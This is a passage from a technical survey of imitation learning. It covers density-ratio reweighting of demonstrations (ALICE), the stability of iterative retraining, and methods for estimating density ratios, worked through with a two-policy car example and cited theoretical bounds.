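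Their third loss combines the two approaches. It takes each demonstrated state, weights it by the density ratio, and compares the next states that follow from the learner's action with those that follow from the expert's action in the same state. The simulator therefore has to be able to start from demonstrated states. With an exact ratio, the guarantee becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + Tε,

with neither u nor ε_B. The recovery cost has not gone away, since an action with lasting consequences now produces a larger ε. The advantage is that training can distinguish expensive mistakes from cheap ones. Suppose F contains only the expert's expected future cost in the car example, and the weights come from policy A's states. A's loss is then 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18, and B's is 0.04 × 0.206 = 0.008. A's loss is about 22 times B's, compared with five times when the loss only counted disagreements. Spencer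 and colleagues call this loss doubly robust, but it still requires the expert to have visited the learner's states.

They illustrate the role of recovery with three small problems. In each, one state costs nothing and every other state costs 1 per step.

- If one correct action leads back to the free state, u is 1. Cloning can still accumulate a cost of order T²ε, because an expert who stays in the free state never demonstrates the way back. FAIL can find the way back in the simulator, and its cost is of order Tε.
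- If the way back takes k steps, no single action restores the expert's distribution of states, and FAIL can also reach T²ε. DAgger can ask the expert for each of the k actions, so its cost is of order kTε.
- If there is no way back, every method can reach T²ε, including DAgger.

If the expert never leaves the free state, C is infinite, so weighting alone does no better than cloning in the first two problems. If the expert did leave it occasionally, a learner with a small weighted loss would have a guarantee of kTε in the second problem, the same as DAgger's.

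### Experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested plain cloning on standard control benchmarks, mostly simulated robots that have to walk or run. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each learner was a neural network trained on 25 expert trajectories. The scores below are average rewards over seven random seeds, with their spread; higher is better.

| Task | Expert | Cloning |
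|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 |
| Hopper | 3554 ± 216 | 3258 ± 396 |
| Walker2d | 5496 ± 89 | 5349 ± 634 |
| HalfCheetah | 4487 ± 164 | 4605 ± 143 |
| Ant | 4186 ± 1081 | 3353 ± 1801 |

Cloning reached 92% of the expert's score on Hopper and 97% on Walker2d. On Ant it reached only 80%, but the spread was too wide to conclude much. An appendix lists slightly different figures for HalfCheetah, 4388 for cloning and 4515 for the expert. It also reports that the average score fell to 4451 on Walker2d and 2919 on Ant when the learner received its previous action as an input. Such a drop would be expected if the learner had begun to copy its own last action, but the spreads overlap heavily.

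Spencer and colleagues take these results as evidence that the benchmarks belong to the easy regime. They also report that cloning achieved reasonable scores when experiments from earlier papers that had found it weak were repeated with better optimisation and other network designs. They argue that cloning, which is the starting point for ALICE, left no room for improvement. They do not report testing the reweighted loss on any task, so their paper supports it only with proofs. For a fairer test, they propose benchmarks in which the learner's policy class differs from the expert's but the demonstrations still cover the necessary states.

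Chae and colleagues compared estimating the learner-to-expert density ratio with setting it to 1. They wanted a single controller that works under different values of gravity or body mass, and they trained it on demonstrations from experts in a few of those conditions. Their method uses discriminators, networks trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from each expert's, and rewards the learner when they classify its behaviour as an expert's. In theory, the discriminators' loss should weight the demonstrations by the density ratio. In practice, the two options gave almost the same results on most tasks, so they set the ratio to 1.

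This is weak evidence against reweighting in general. The weights affected only the discriminators, while the policy learned by reinforcement learning on states it visited. Cloning doesn't train the policy on the states it visits, so correct weights may matter more there. The estimation method also normalised the weights and raised them to a power, which can bring them closer to 1. Still, the comparison suggests that a learner with access to the environment may not need the ratio.

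### How common is the Goldilocks regime?

Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is relatively common in real applications, but they do not measure C in any of them. Their claim requires that misspecification is common and that the expert covers the learner's states when it occurs. There is much better evidence for misspecification than for coverage.

In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues list several causes of misspecification. A human driver may recognise hand gestures at a junction that a car's sensors miss. Walking robots often learn from simulated experts that have information a real robot cannot measure. A humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies, and even two robots of the same model differ through wear and manufacturing faults. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined learners that see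 less than their expert and tried to separate the effect of limited data from that of misspecification. Its experiments suggest that misspecification may be the more fundamental reason why cloning's error grows with the horizon. DAgger performed best in all its tasks with deterministic dynamics, and this result favours interaction with the expert.

Some of these causes also undermine weighting directly. Weights cannot make up for information that only the expert has, and if the learner has a different body, the expert's action may be wrong for it.

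A learner that cannot copy the expert may also have to visit states the expert never visited. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where a barrier blocked the expert's route for the learner only. The demonstrations don't cover the detour, so C is infinite for any learner that takes it. Cloning did poorly. Their method, GUITAR, learns a reward function that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the policy on it by reinforcement learning in the environment. Its practice runs start from states in a chosen dataset, which in this test came from the best policy the learner could execute. With the barrier in place, GUITAR was the only interactive method they tested that solved the maze, but this extra data was very well chosen and gave it an advantage. They did not test weighted cloning.

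Their theory also supports interacting with the environment, under an assumption they call approximate policy completeness. It requires that, on the expert's states and for every reward function under consideration, the best policy in the class can improve on the current policy almost as much as an unrestricted choice of actions could. The performance loss from misspecification then grows only linearly with T, given unlimited expert data and accurate policy optimisation. Without some such structure, efficient learning is impossible in general. A lower bound by Jia and colleagues shows that the number of queries needed to the expert or the simulator can grow in proportion to the number of policies in the class, which may be as large as 2^T.

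*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) cites a proof that learning from a fixed set of demonstrations must depend on a coverage coefficient if the policy class does not contain the expert. A quantity like C therefore limits such methods. This supports the condition Spencer and colleagues impose, but it doesn't show that weighting makes the best use of the available coverage.

Continuous actions can make imitation fail even when the policy class contains the expert. The main construction of Simchowitz and colleagues has two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not reveal which system the learner faces. A small error then pushes the learner in a direction that the expert never demonstrated. For smooth, deterministic learners, the error when deployed is at least proportional to 1.05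 to the power T times the best achievable training error, until it reaches a ceiling. At 100 steps, this factor is about 130. Spencer and colleagues would place the problem in the easy regime, because the initial error would vanish with unlimited data. With finite data it behaves like the hard regime, and reweighting cannot help because the demonstrations do not include the states these errors lead to.

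Simchowitz and colleagues' result assumes that the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics. A learner that knew them could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, so the result is a reason to want access to a simulator. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations also prevent the exponential growth without any weights, provided that the expert stabilises the system and both policies are smooth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) follows up by studying both exploratory data collection and the prediction of several actions at once.

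The ALICE bound is also difficult to apply to continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can approximate a smooth function on an interval to within 1/n from n examples and still have a disagreement rate of 1, which makes the bound uTε useless. A weighted squared error is easy to train on, but it yields a guarantee only if the future cost changes gradually with the action, a condition their construction violates.

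For language models and other sequence models, where actions are discrete, Rohatgi and colleagues ask how close a misspecified learner can come to the best policy in its class. Even with unlimited data, the squared Hellinger distance between the log-loss cloner's distribution of episodes and the expert's can exceed the smallest distance any policy in the class achieves by a factor proportional to T. If every policy in the class gives each action at least 1/W of the probability the expert gives it, the factor is at most of order T log W for a fixed failure probability.

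They then prove that a factor proportional to T is unavoidable for a broad group of methods that choose the policy for each step in turn. The choice at each step may depend on the expert's policy up to that step and on the learner's own earlier policies. This group includes interactive methods that train one time step at a time, and also ALICE with one policy per step, since the exact density ratio depends only on those same policies. So in the worst case, even perfect weights do not remove this dependence on the horizon. The result is consistent with the uTε bound, which also grows with T and starts from the error per step. The proof uses a class with separate policies for each step, and the best policy in it is exponentially close to the expert, so the theorem may have little bearing on the much larger mismatches that occur in practice.

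In theory, a loss on whole episodes can do better here than either weighting or interaction. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method called the ρ-estimator keeps the factor constant without interaction. It compares each candidate policy with its strongest alternative, using the ratio of the probabilities that the two assign to an entire episode. It then applies a bounded function to that ratio so that a few improbable episodes cannot dominate. The search over pairs of policies makes the method impractical for large networks. For a simple family of sequence models with two possible tokens, they give a polynomial-time method that lowers the factor to about T/K for any fixed K, with more computation needed as K increases.

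Even knowing exactly how the expert behaves on the learner's own outputs may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the expert's outputs are points in a plane, normally distributed around (−2, 2), and only the vertical coordinate affects the reward. If the learner's outputs must be centred horizontally at 0 but can be centred at any height, the closest match to the expert is at (0, 2), which keeps the expert's height. If the learner's two coordinates must be equal, the closest match is at (0, 0), and its reward is only 0.5. The height drops in the second case because the match also depends on horizontal position, which has no effect on the reward. Correcting the state distribution would not change this, because the error comes from treating all disagreements with the expert as equally important.

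## Training when the weights depend on the policy

The weighted loss requires the learner's state distribution, which exists only once a learner has been trained. Retraining with the weights then changes the policy and therefore the distribution. Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem. In the car example, the weights were correct for policy A, but using them led to the choice of policy B instead.

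The circularity, like weighting itself, matters only when the policy class is misspecified. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a general version of this for models that influence the data used to retrain them. An unrestricted learner's best answer stays the same if the model changes only how often each input occurs and every input keeps a positive probability.

### One policy per time step

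Ross and Bagnell avoid the circularity by training a separate policy for each time step, a method called forward training. They query the expert for labels at every step. Spencer and colleagues replace the queries with weighted demonstrations.

The environment determines the state at step 1, so the expert and the learner start from the same distribution and all the weights for that step are 1. Engineers train the first policy on the first step of every demonstration and freeze it. They then run it for one step from many starting states to sample the learner's states at step 2. They compare this sample with the expert's states at step 2 to obtain weights, train the second policy with those weights, and freeze it. For step 3 they run the first policy and then the second, and continue in this way up to step T.

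Let hₜ(a | s) be the probability that the policy for step t gives to action a in state s, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that this action leads to state s′. Then

d_L,t+1(s′) = Σ over s and a of d_L,t(s) hₜ(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

The learner's distribution at step t therefore depends only on the policies for steps 1 to t − 1, which are already frozen, and not on hₜ, which acts after the state has occurred. So each step is an ordinary covariate-shift problem with a fixed target. If the weighted loss is at most ε at every step, the bound uTε holds.

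In the car example, A makes fewer mistakes than B when the chance of being on the verge is below 4.76%, and more when it is above. If the car starts on the road, forward training selects A for the first six steps. By step 7 the chance has risen to 5.3%, so it selects B, and it keeps switching between the two after that. The rate of disagreement never exceeds 4.76%, slightly better than B's long-run 4.85%. But the car then spends roughly 4% to 5.5% of its time on the verge, compared with 3% under B alone, because the loss counts all disagreements equally even though A's mistakes do more harm than B's.

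The main drawback is that every step needs its own policy and its own set of weights, so a 1,000-step drive needs 1,000 of each. With 100 fresh rollouts for each policy, the simulator has to compute about 50 million steps. Continuing the same 100 rollouts from one policy to the next would take only 100,000 steps, but each policy would then be tested on the same rollouts that supplied its training weights. Demonstrations also become scarce, since 25 recorded drives give each policy only 25 examples. Ross and colleagues add that training cannot stop before the last step, and they consider the method impractical when the number of steps, T, is large or undefined. FAIL also trains one policy per step, and *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) proves that it needs only a polynomial number of samples to learn a near-optimal policy.

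### Refitting a single policy

Most applications call for one policy that acts at every step. The obvious way to train it is to run the current policy, compute new weights, refit using only those weights, and repeat. In the car example, this never settles:

| Source of the weights | A's weighted loss | B's weighted loss | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (equal weights) | 0.02 | 0.049 | A |
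| Policy A | 0.20 | 0.04 | B |
| Policy B | 0.03 | 0.0485 | A |

Cloning selects A. After that, training selects B if the weight on verge examples is above 2.38 and A if it is below. When A drives, the verge is common, so its rollouts give those examples a weight of 10. A's mistakes there then count heavily, and training selects B. When B drives, the verge is rare again, the weight falls to 1.5, and training returns to A. Neither policy is selected under the weights from its own rollouts. More data would not help, because these figures are already exact.

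### Accumulating the losses

ALICE avoids relying on the latest rollouts alone. Each round of its training loop has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states it visits.
2. Estimate the density ratio for every demonstrated state.
3. Add the resulting weighted loss to the losses from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy to minimise the sum.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the policy that did best in validation. The algorithm is DAgger with stored losses in place of new expert labels. Because every round weights the same demonstrations, adding up the losses is equivalent to averaging each demonstrated state's weights over the rounds, so an implementation only has to store one running average per state.

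Starting from A, the totals in the car example are as follows (some rounds omitted):

| Round | Policy run | A's total loss | B's total loss | Average verge weight | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.200 | 0.0400 | 10.00 | B |
| 2 | B | 0.230 | 0.0885 | 5.75 | B |
| 3 | B | 0.260 | 0.1370 | 4.33 | B |
| 6 | B | 0.350 | 0.2825 | 2.92 | B |
| 9 | B | 0.440 | 0.4280 | 2.44 | B |
| 10 | B | 0.470 | 0.4765 | 2.35 | A |
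| 11 | A | 0.670 | 0.5165 | 3.05 | B |

Each round with A gives B a lead of 0.16, and each round with B reduces that lead by 0.0185. A therefore returns in rounds 11, 21 and 30, and is used in about 10% of rounds in the long run. Stopping after round 10 and keeping the newest policy would mean deploying A.

Validation prevents this if each candidate's weights come from its own fresh rollouts. On held-out demonstrations weighted this way, A has a loss of 0.20 and B a loss of 0.0485, so the algorithm returns B. Using one fixed set of weights for both candidates would be unreliable, since A has the lower loss under B's weights.

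### The no-regret argument

Let Wᵢ(π) be the loss of policy π with the weights from round i. If the weights are exact, Wᵢ(π) is how often π disagrees with the expert on the states that round i's policy visits. DAgger measures the same quantity by having the expert label those states, so Ross and colleagues' analysis of DAgger applies here.

Let ε_N be the lowest average loss that any single policy in the class achieves over all N rounds, chosen in hindsight. The average regret, γ_N, is how much worse the actual sequence of policies did:

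γ_N = (1/N) Σ from i = 1 to N of Wᵢ(policy i) − ε_N.

A procedure is called no-regret if γ_N shrinks to zero (or below) as N grows. The term Wᵢ(policy i) is the loss of policy i on its own states, which is the quantity that the performance difference lemma requires. The average of these losses is ε_N + γ_N, and the best policy in the sequence can't be worse than the average, so

J(best policy in the sequence) ≤ J(expert) + uT(ε_N + γ_N).

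A policy picked at random from the sequence has the same guarantee on average, as Ross and colleagues point out, but the last policy does not.

Regret vanishes only if one more round cannot change the policy much. Suppose each round's loss has a slope of at most G with respect to the policy's parameters and a curvature of at least κ, meaning that the slope changes by at least κ per unit of distance (strong convexity). After n rounds, the sum has a curvature of at least nκ, so the newest loss can have moved its minimum by at most G/(nκ). Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give the resulting bound:

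γ_N ≤ G²(ln N + 1)/(2κN).

With G and κ equal to 1, this is 0.028 after 100 rounds.

Without curvature, a tiny change in the totals can move the minimum from one end of the policy class to the other, as it does between A and B. Spencer and colleagues therefore recommend a strongly convex substitute for the disagreement rate, or regularisation that limits how far the policy moves in each round. For non-convex losses, they suggest weighted-majority methods, which weight several candidate predictors. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not cover neural network policies, which are the most common kind. Cheng and Boots note, however, that the DAgger family has worked well with neural networks.

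In the car example, the regret does not vanish. When A is used in about 10% of rounds, the policies in use have an average loss of 0.064, whereas A or B alone would each average 0.048 on the same rounds. The difference is about 0.017 per round, and no other sequence of As and Bs can make it smaller in the long run. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that this problem is general when the loss counts disagreements. For every horizon of at least three steps, they construct a task in which the policy in use always has a loss of at least 1 − 1/T, while some fixed policy averages at most 1/2 in hindsight. The result holds for every algorithm that chooses one policy from the class in each round, even at random.

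They fix this by drawing a new policy from the class at every time step. The loss is then linear in the probabilities used for the draw, and standard online algorithms can drive the regret to zero. Drawing only once, at the start of each episode, would not have this effect because the car would still spend whole episodes under A.

The guarantee also depends on ε_N, which training does not control directly. It is the error of the best single policy on a mixture of the states visited in all rounds, including those visited by poor early policies. If no policy in the class does well on that mixture, ε_N is large even with zero regret. Cheng and Boots give an example in which ε_N can be arbitrarily large although the class contains a perfect policy.

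### When the policies converge

Choosing the best of N policies takes extra rollouts, so it is easier to keep the last one. Cheng and Boots show when this is safe, using a stability constant θ = β/κ. Here κ is the curvature, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the policy that generates the states changes.

If θ is below 1, the policies trained on accumulated losses converge. After N rounds, the last policy's loss exceeds a floor by at most a constant times N^(2θ − 2). The floor is the lowest error that the policy class can achieve on the states one policy visits, for whichever policy makes that error largest. The bound on the excess shrinks as 1/N when θ = 0.5, but when θ = 0.9, reducing it by a factor of ten takes 100,000 times as many rounds. Cheng and Boots prove that the rate is tight and that the policies can diverge if θ is above 1.

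Their example has two steps. The state at step 2 is θ times the first action, the expert's action always equals the state, and the learner must use the same number x as its action at both steps. Only the second step has a loss. On the state produced by a policy y, the loss of x is (θy − x)², so the best response to y is θy. The policy x = 0 has zero loss on the state it produces. With θ = 10 and a first policy of 1, minimizing the accumulated losses gives 10, 55 and 220, each ten times the average of all the policies before it. With θ = 0.5, the sequence begins 1, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and falls slowly towards 0.

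In the same example, accumulating the losses prevents divergence for some values of θ but not others. If θ is −2, refitting on the latest state alone gives 1, −2, 4, −8 and keeps growing. Accumulating the losses gives 1, −2, 1, 0 and then stays at 0, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the average. With θ = 10, all the errors have the same sign, so averaging only slows the divergence. With θ = 0.5, accumulation slows convergence, since refitting on the latest state alone would halve the error every round.

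A similar condition comes from research on performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, for instance, and thereby make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse retraining on the latest data alone. Let m be the furthest that the data distribution moves per unit change in the model's parameters, measured by how much probability has to shift and how far. Let b be the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss changes, with respect to either the data or the parameters. Retraining converges if

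mb/κ < 1,

and the distance to the limit shrinks by at least this factor in every round. The product mb is an upper bound on Cheng and Boots's β, so both results require the distribution to respond weakly to the policy relative to the curvature of the loss.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. In their example with a linear loss, which has no curvature, the model alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the data respond. Their theorem for finite samples allows a response only half as strong and requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Retraining also converges with one gradient step per round instead of a complete refit, under a stricter limit on the response.

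Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that the convergence rate of retraining on only the latest data cannot be improved in general. They then study training on a combination of past datasets, which is close to what ALICE does with its losses. For one class of problems, averaging the last two datasets raises the limit on the response from 1 to about 1.155, although this limit uses a different measure of how far the distribution moves. The gain is modest, and the possible end points of training do not change.

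Engineers rarely know these constants for a real robot, but Ross and colleagues' experiments fit the general pattern. One baseline, a version of the earlier algorithm SEARN, replaced the whole policy in each round with one trained on the latest policy's states. It was unstable in the video game Super Mario Bros., where every action affects what the player meets next. It did about as well as DAgger in handwriting recognition, where the policy's output affects only one part of the next input, the previously predicted letter. DAgger reached 85.5% accuracy on that task, compared with 83.6% for cloning. The algorithms had access to an expert's labels in both tasks, so errors in density ratios did not affect the results.

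### Stabilising the loop with a penalty

A penalty that adds curvature can make an unstable problem stable. Cheng and Boots add a penalty with curvature κ, multiplied by λ. This lowers the stability constant from θ to θ/(1 + λ), so any λ above θ − 1 brings the constant below 1, which makes the problem stable. But the guarantee on the last policy's loss can worsen by a factor of 1 + λ.

One penalty Cheng and Boots propose is the learner's error on the expert's own states. In ALICE, adding this penalty with coefficient λ changes the weight of a demonstrated state from the density ratio r(s) to r(s) + λ. This requires no extra data, since the demonstrations are already available. They also analyse letting the expert take some of the actions during rollouts, but ALICE has no expert available to do so.

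The penalty can make training settle on the wrong policy. With λ = 6 in the car example, A's loss on its own weights becomes 0.20 + 6 × 0.02 = 0.32, and B's becomes 0.04 + 6 × 0.049 = 0.334. Training then selects A in every round, which ends the cycle, but A is the cloned policy and makes mistakes in 20% of its steps. A choice between two policies does not meet the theorem's convexity condition, but the danger is general, because a stronger pull towards the demonstrations also undoes more of the correction.

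Hardt finds a similar trade-off for models that influence the outcomes they predict. A strong enough quadratic penalty makes retraining converge however strong the positive feedback is, but it also changes the scale of the limit. If the influence is linear, two retraining steps are enough to calculate the limit without the penalty. This calculation assumes an unrestricted learner, so it does not carry over to a misspecified policy.

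### A stable policy may not be the best one

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals that coincide in ordinary supervised learning. In imitation learning, a policy is performatively stable if no other policy in the class has a lower loss on the states that the stable policy visits. A policy is performatively optimal if no other policy in the class has a lower loss when each policy is evaluated on the states it visits itself. Refitting can only search for a stable policy, because it chooses each new policy as if the state distribution were fixed, even though a different policy would visit different states.

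If A and B are the only options, B is optimal and neither is stable. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, although the optimum is ½.

Li and Zhang's mixtures give the car example a stable policy. Suppose that at every step the car uses A with probability 0.54 and B otherwise. It then spends 4.76% of its time on the verge, and A and B both have a weighted loss of 0.0476, so refitting favours neither. Using A with probability 0.33 gives a lower error rate on the mixture's own states, 4.47%, but that mixture is not stable. The car then spends only 3.8% of its time on the verge, where A makes all its mistakes, so refitting would shift towards A. If the aim is to stay off the verge, B alone is better than either mixture.

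Under conditions like those for convergence, Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between the parameters of the two kinds of policy by 2Gₛm/κ, where Gₛ is the fastest rate at which the loss itself changes with the data. A weak response therefore makes retraining converge and keeps the result close to the optimum. Searching for the optimum directly is harder, because a policy's loss on its own states can be non-convex even when its loss on any fixed set of states is strongly convex.

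### Dynamic importance weighting

Supervised learning with deep networks has a different circularity, even though the test distribution is fixed. Density ratios are hard to estimate from raw images and much easier to estimate from a trained classifier's features, but training the classifier properly requires the ratios. In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020) first tried training a classifier without weights and using its features to estimate the ratios once. This was only slightly better than using no features, because the classifier was biased towards the training distribution.

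After a few passes with the examples weighted equally, dynamic importance weighting repeats two steps in every mini-batch, the small group of examples used for one training step. It first holds the network fixed and chooses weights that make the training examples' features match those of a small sample from the test distribution. It then holds the weights fixed and updates the network. A simpler version matches the network's losses instead of its features. The weights then need only give the right average loss for the current network, which is easier than estimating the true ratio everywhere. In *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recommend combining weight estimation and training in this way because errors in a separate first estimate carry over into the predictor.

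Under a fixed test distribution, the true ratio for each example is constant, so better features can bring the estimates closer to it. In imitation learning, the true ratio changes with every policy update. Frequent re-estimation keeps the weights up to date, but it does not prevent a cycle like the one between A and B. An implementation of ALICE that estimates ratios from the policy network's own features has to deal with both problems.

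## Estimating the ratio from demonstrations and rollouts

ALICE needs a new density ratio whenever the policy changes. In the two-state car example, counting is enough: an engineer divides the share of rollout states on the verge by the share of demonstrated states there. But a real car's state includes continuous quantities such as position and speed, so the same state almost never occurs twice. The engineer then has to fit a model of the ratio to two samples, n_E states from the demonstrations and n_L states from rollouts of the current learner. (Without rollouts, the ratio has to come from recorded transitions, which is harder.)

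### Dividing one density by another

The obvious approach is to fit one density to the demonstrations and another to the rollouts, then divide the second by the first. The result is very sensitive to errors when the denominator is small. On the verge, policy A's density is 0.20 and the expert's is 0.02, so the ratio is 10. An error of 0.01 in the policy's density changes the ratio to 9.5 or 10.5, but the same error in the expert's density changes it to 6.7 or 20. Density estimation is also hard. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) point out in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that the standard method, which places a smooth bump on every sample, needs exponentially more samples as the number of dimensions grows.

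Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Probability Density Estimation Based Imitation Learning*, ran into this problem with the opposite ratio, expert over learner, which they used as part of a reward for reinforcement learning. They fitted normal distributions to the states. When the learner reached a state unlike any it had visited before, its estimated density there was close to zero, so the reward could be enormous without justification. They call this a misleading reward. To prevent it, they divide the expert density by a mixture of the two densities. With equal parts of each, ratios of 10 and 20 become 1.82 and 1.90, and no ratio can exceed 2. On Pendulum, a control task with only a few state variables, the learner performed poorly without the mixture. They expect good density estimates to be even harder to obtain for images.

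The learner-to-expert ratio divides by the expert's density, so the estimate is worst in rarely demonstrated states, which are the ones reweighting is supposed to correct. Direct methods estimate the ratio without fitting either density. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (2025) notes, in their favor, that the ratio can be simple even when both densities are complicated, but it treats the choice between estimating densities and estimating ratios as an open question.

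### Turning a classifier's odds into a ratio

The most common direct method trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Label each rollout state "learner" and each demonstrated state "expert", and let c(s) be the classifier's probability that state s came from the learner. By Bayes' rule, the correct output is

c(s) = n_L d_L(s) / [n_L d_L(s) + n_E d_E(s)].

Dividing this by 1 − c(s) gives the odds, and the common denominator cancels:

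c(s)/[1 − c(s)] = (n_L/n_E) × r(s).

The estimated ratio is therefore

r-hat(s) = (n_E/n_L) × c(s)/[1 − c(s)].

Log loss is a suitable training objective because its expected value is lowest when the classifier outputs the correct probabilities. Any classifier that outputs probabilities works, and engineers can choose its settings by ordinary cross-validation.

The factor n_E/n_L corrects for unequal sample sizes. With 500 demonstrated states and 5,000 rollout states, the correct output on the verge is 0.990, which gives odds of 100. Multiplying by the factor of one tenth gives the ratio, 10. Omitting the factor makes every weight ten times too large. That doesn't change which policy has the lowest weighted loss, but it changes the relative strength of any penalty and the effect of a fixed clipping threshold. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural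 Density Estimation* (2026) also rescales the estimated ratio so that it averages 1 over the reference sample, which here would be the demonstrations.

The correction does not solve every problem with unequal sample sizes. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites experiments by Awaya and colleagues in which classifier-based ratio estimates were severely biased when the sizes differed or the two distributions overlapped poorly.

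### Good accuracy, bad weights

Suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of states from the expert and from policy A. A perfect classifier outputs 0.449 on the road and 10/11, or 0.909, on the verge. Compare it with two classifiers that are wrong only on the verge:

| Output on the verge | Accuracy | Log loss | Verge weight | A's weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 59% | 0.648 | 5.7 | 0.11 |
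| 0.909 (correct) | 59% | 0.646 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 59% | 0.647 | 19 | 0.38 |

All three classifiers predict "learner" on the verge and "expert" on the road, so they all reach the highest possible accuracy. Their log losses differ by less than 0.3%, but the largest verge weight is more than three times the smallest. Converting c to odds multiplies a small error in c by about (1 + r)², which is 121 on the verge and only 3.3 on the road.

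High accuracy therefore doesn't ensure good weights. The classifier has to be calibrated on the rare states, so that about 90% of those it gives a probability of 0.9 came from the learner. This is hard to check because the demonstrations contain few of them. Of 500 demonstrated states, about ten are on the verge, and a test set made from a fifth of the data would contain about two. Measuring the verge weight to within about 10% takes roughly 100 demonstrated verge states, or 5,000 demonstrated states in all.

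Chance variation in the number of verge states does less harm than this suggests. If a sample of 500 contains seven of them instead of ten, a flexible classifier trained on it gives each a weight of about 14.3. Their total weight is then the same as that of ten states with a weight of 10, so the verge still gets its correct 20% of the total. The exact weight of 10 would give it only 14%. Errors from miscalibration do not cancel in this way.

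The weights should average close to 1 over the demonstrations. The classifiers in the table give averages of 0.91 and 1.18, while the average of the exact weights varies by about 0.06 from one sample of 500 to another. Checking the average would usually catch a weight of 19 but could easily miss one of 5.7. A second check compares the weighted demonstrations with rollouts, for instance on average speed or the share of time on the verge. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* lists this second check alongside calibration and agreement between separately trained classifiers.

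### KLIEP, least squares and kernel mean matching

Other methods fit the ratio itself. In the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP), Sugiyama and colleagues write r-hat as a sum of Gaussian bumps with non-negative coefficients. They centre the bumps on test states, which here means rollout states, because the ratio is largest where the learner spends its time. If r-hat is correct, then r-hat(s) × d_E(s) equals d_L(s), so KLIEP minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from d_L to this product. Only one term of the divergence depends on r-hat, which leaves a convex problem:

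maximise the average of log r-hat(s) over the learner's states,
subject to an average r-hat(s) of 1 over the expert's states.

For the car, this means maximising 0.8 log r-hat(road) + 0.2 log r-hat(verge) subject to 0.98 r-hat(road) + 0.02 r-hat(verge) = 1. The solution is r-hat(road) = 0.816 and r-hat(verge) = 10, which are the true ratios. Cross-validation for KLIEP splits only the learner's states, which suits imitation learning because rollouts are easier to collect than demonstrations.

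The estimate depends heavily on the width of the bumps. In a one-dimensional test by Sugiyama and colleagues, narrow bumps made the estimate fluctuate wildly and wide ones smoothed away its peak, but cross-validation found a reasonable width. An average weight below 1 is a sign that some of the learner's states have no demonstrations, but KLIEP's constraint hides this sign by forcing the average to 1. Rescaling a classifier's weights to average 1 also hides it.

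Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, minimise the average squared error of r-hat over the expert's states. Expanding the square gives a term in r², which is constant, and a term in r-hat × r. By the importance-weighting identity, the average of the second over the expert's states equals the average of r-hat over the learner's. What remains is

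½ × (average of r-hat(s)² over the expert's states) − (average of r-hat(s) over the learner's states),

and neither average requires the true ratio. If r-hat is again a sum of bumps, and its coefficients may be negative, the minimum is the solution of a system of linear equations. Leave-one-out cross-validation also has an exact formula. In tests with up to 20 dimensions and further tests on applications, Kanamori and colleagues found this version about as accurate as the best alternative and faster to compute.

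The penalty that stabilises the equations mainly affects rare states. Adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients changes the car's weights to

r-hat(road) = 0.80/(0.98 + λ) and r-hat(verge) = 0.20/(0.02 + λ).

With λ = 0.02, the road weight falls only from 0.816 to 0.80, but the verge weight falls from 10 to 5.

Kernel mean matching, introduced by Huang and colleagues, chooses a separate weight for each demonstrated state. It minimises the distance between the average kernel features of the rollouts and the weighted average for the demonstrations. A state's kernel features describe how similar it is to every other state. Each weight must lie between 0 and a cap B, and the average weight must be within a set tolerance of 1. With the usual tolerance and 100 demonstrated states, the average can range from 0.1 to 1.9. Because the method produces no weights for new states, engineers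 can't use held-out states to choose the kernel width, the cap or the tolerance. A popular rule sets the width to the median distance between samples, but Kanamori and colleagues see no strong justification for it.

All these methods estimate the ratio first and train the policy afterwards. Zhang, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, combine the two. For a loss of at most m and any weights g(s), they prove that

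½ × (loss on the learner's states)² ≤ (loss weighted by g)² + m² × (average of (g − r)² over the expert's states).

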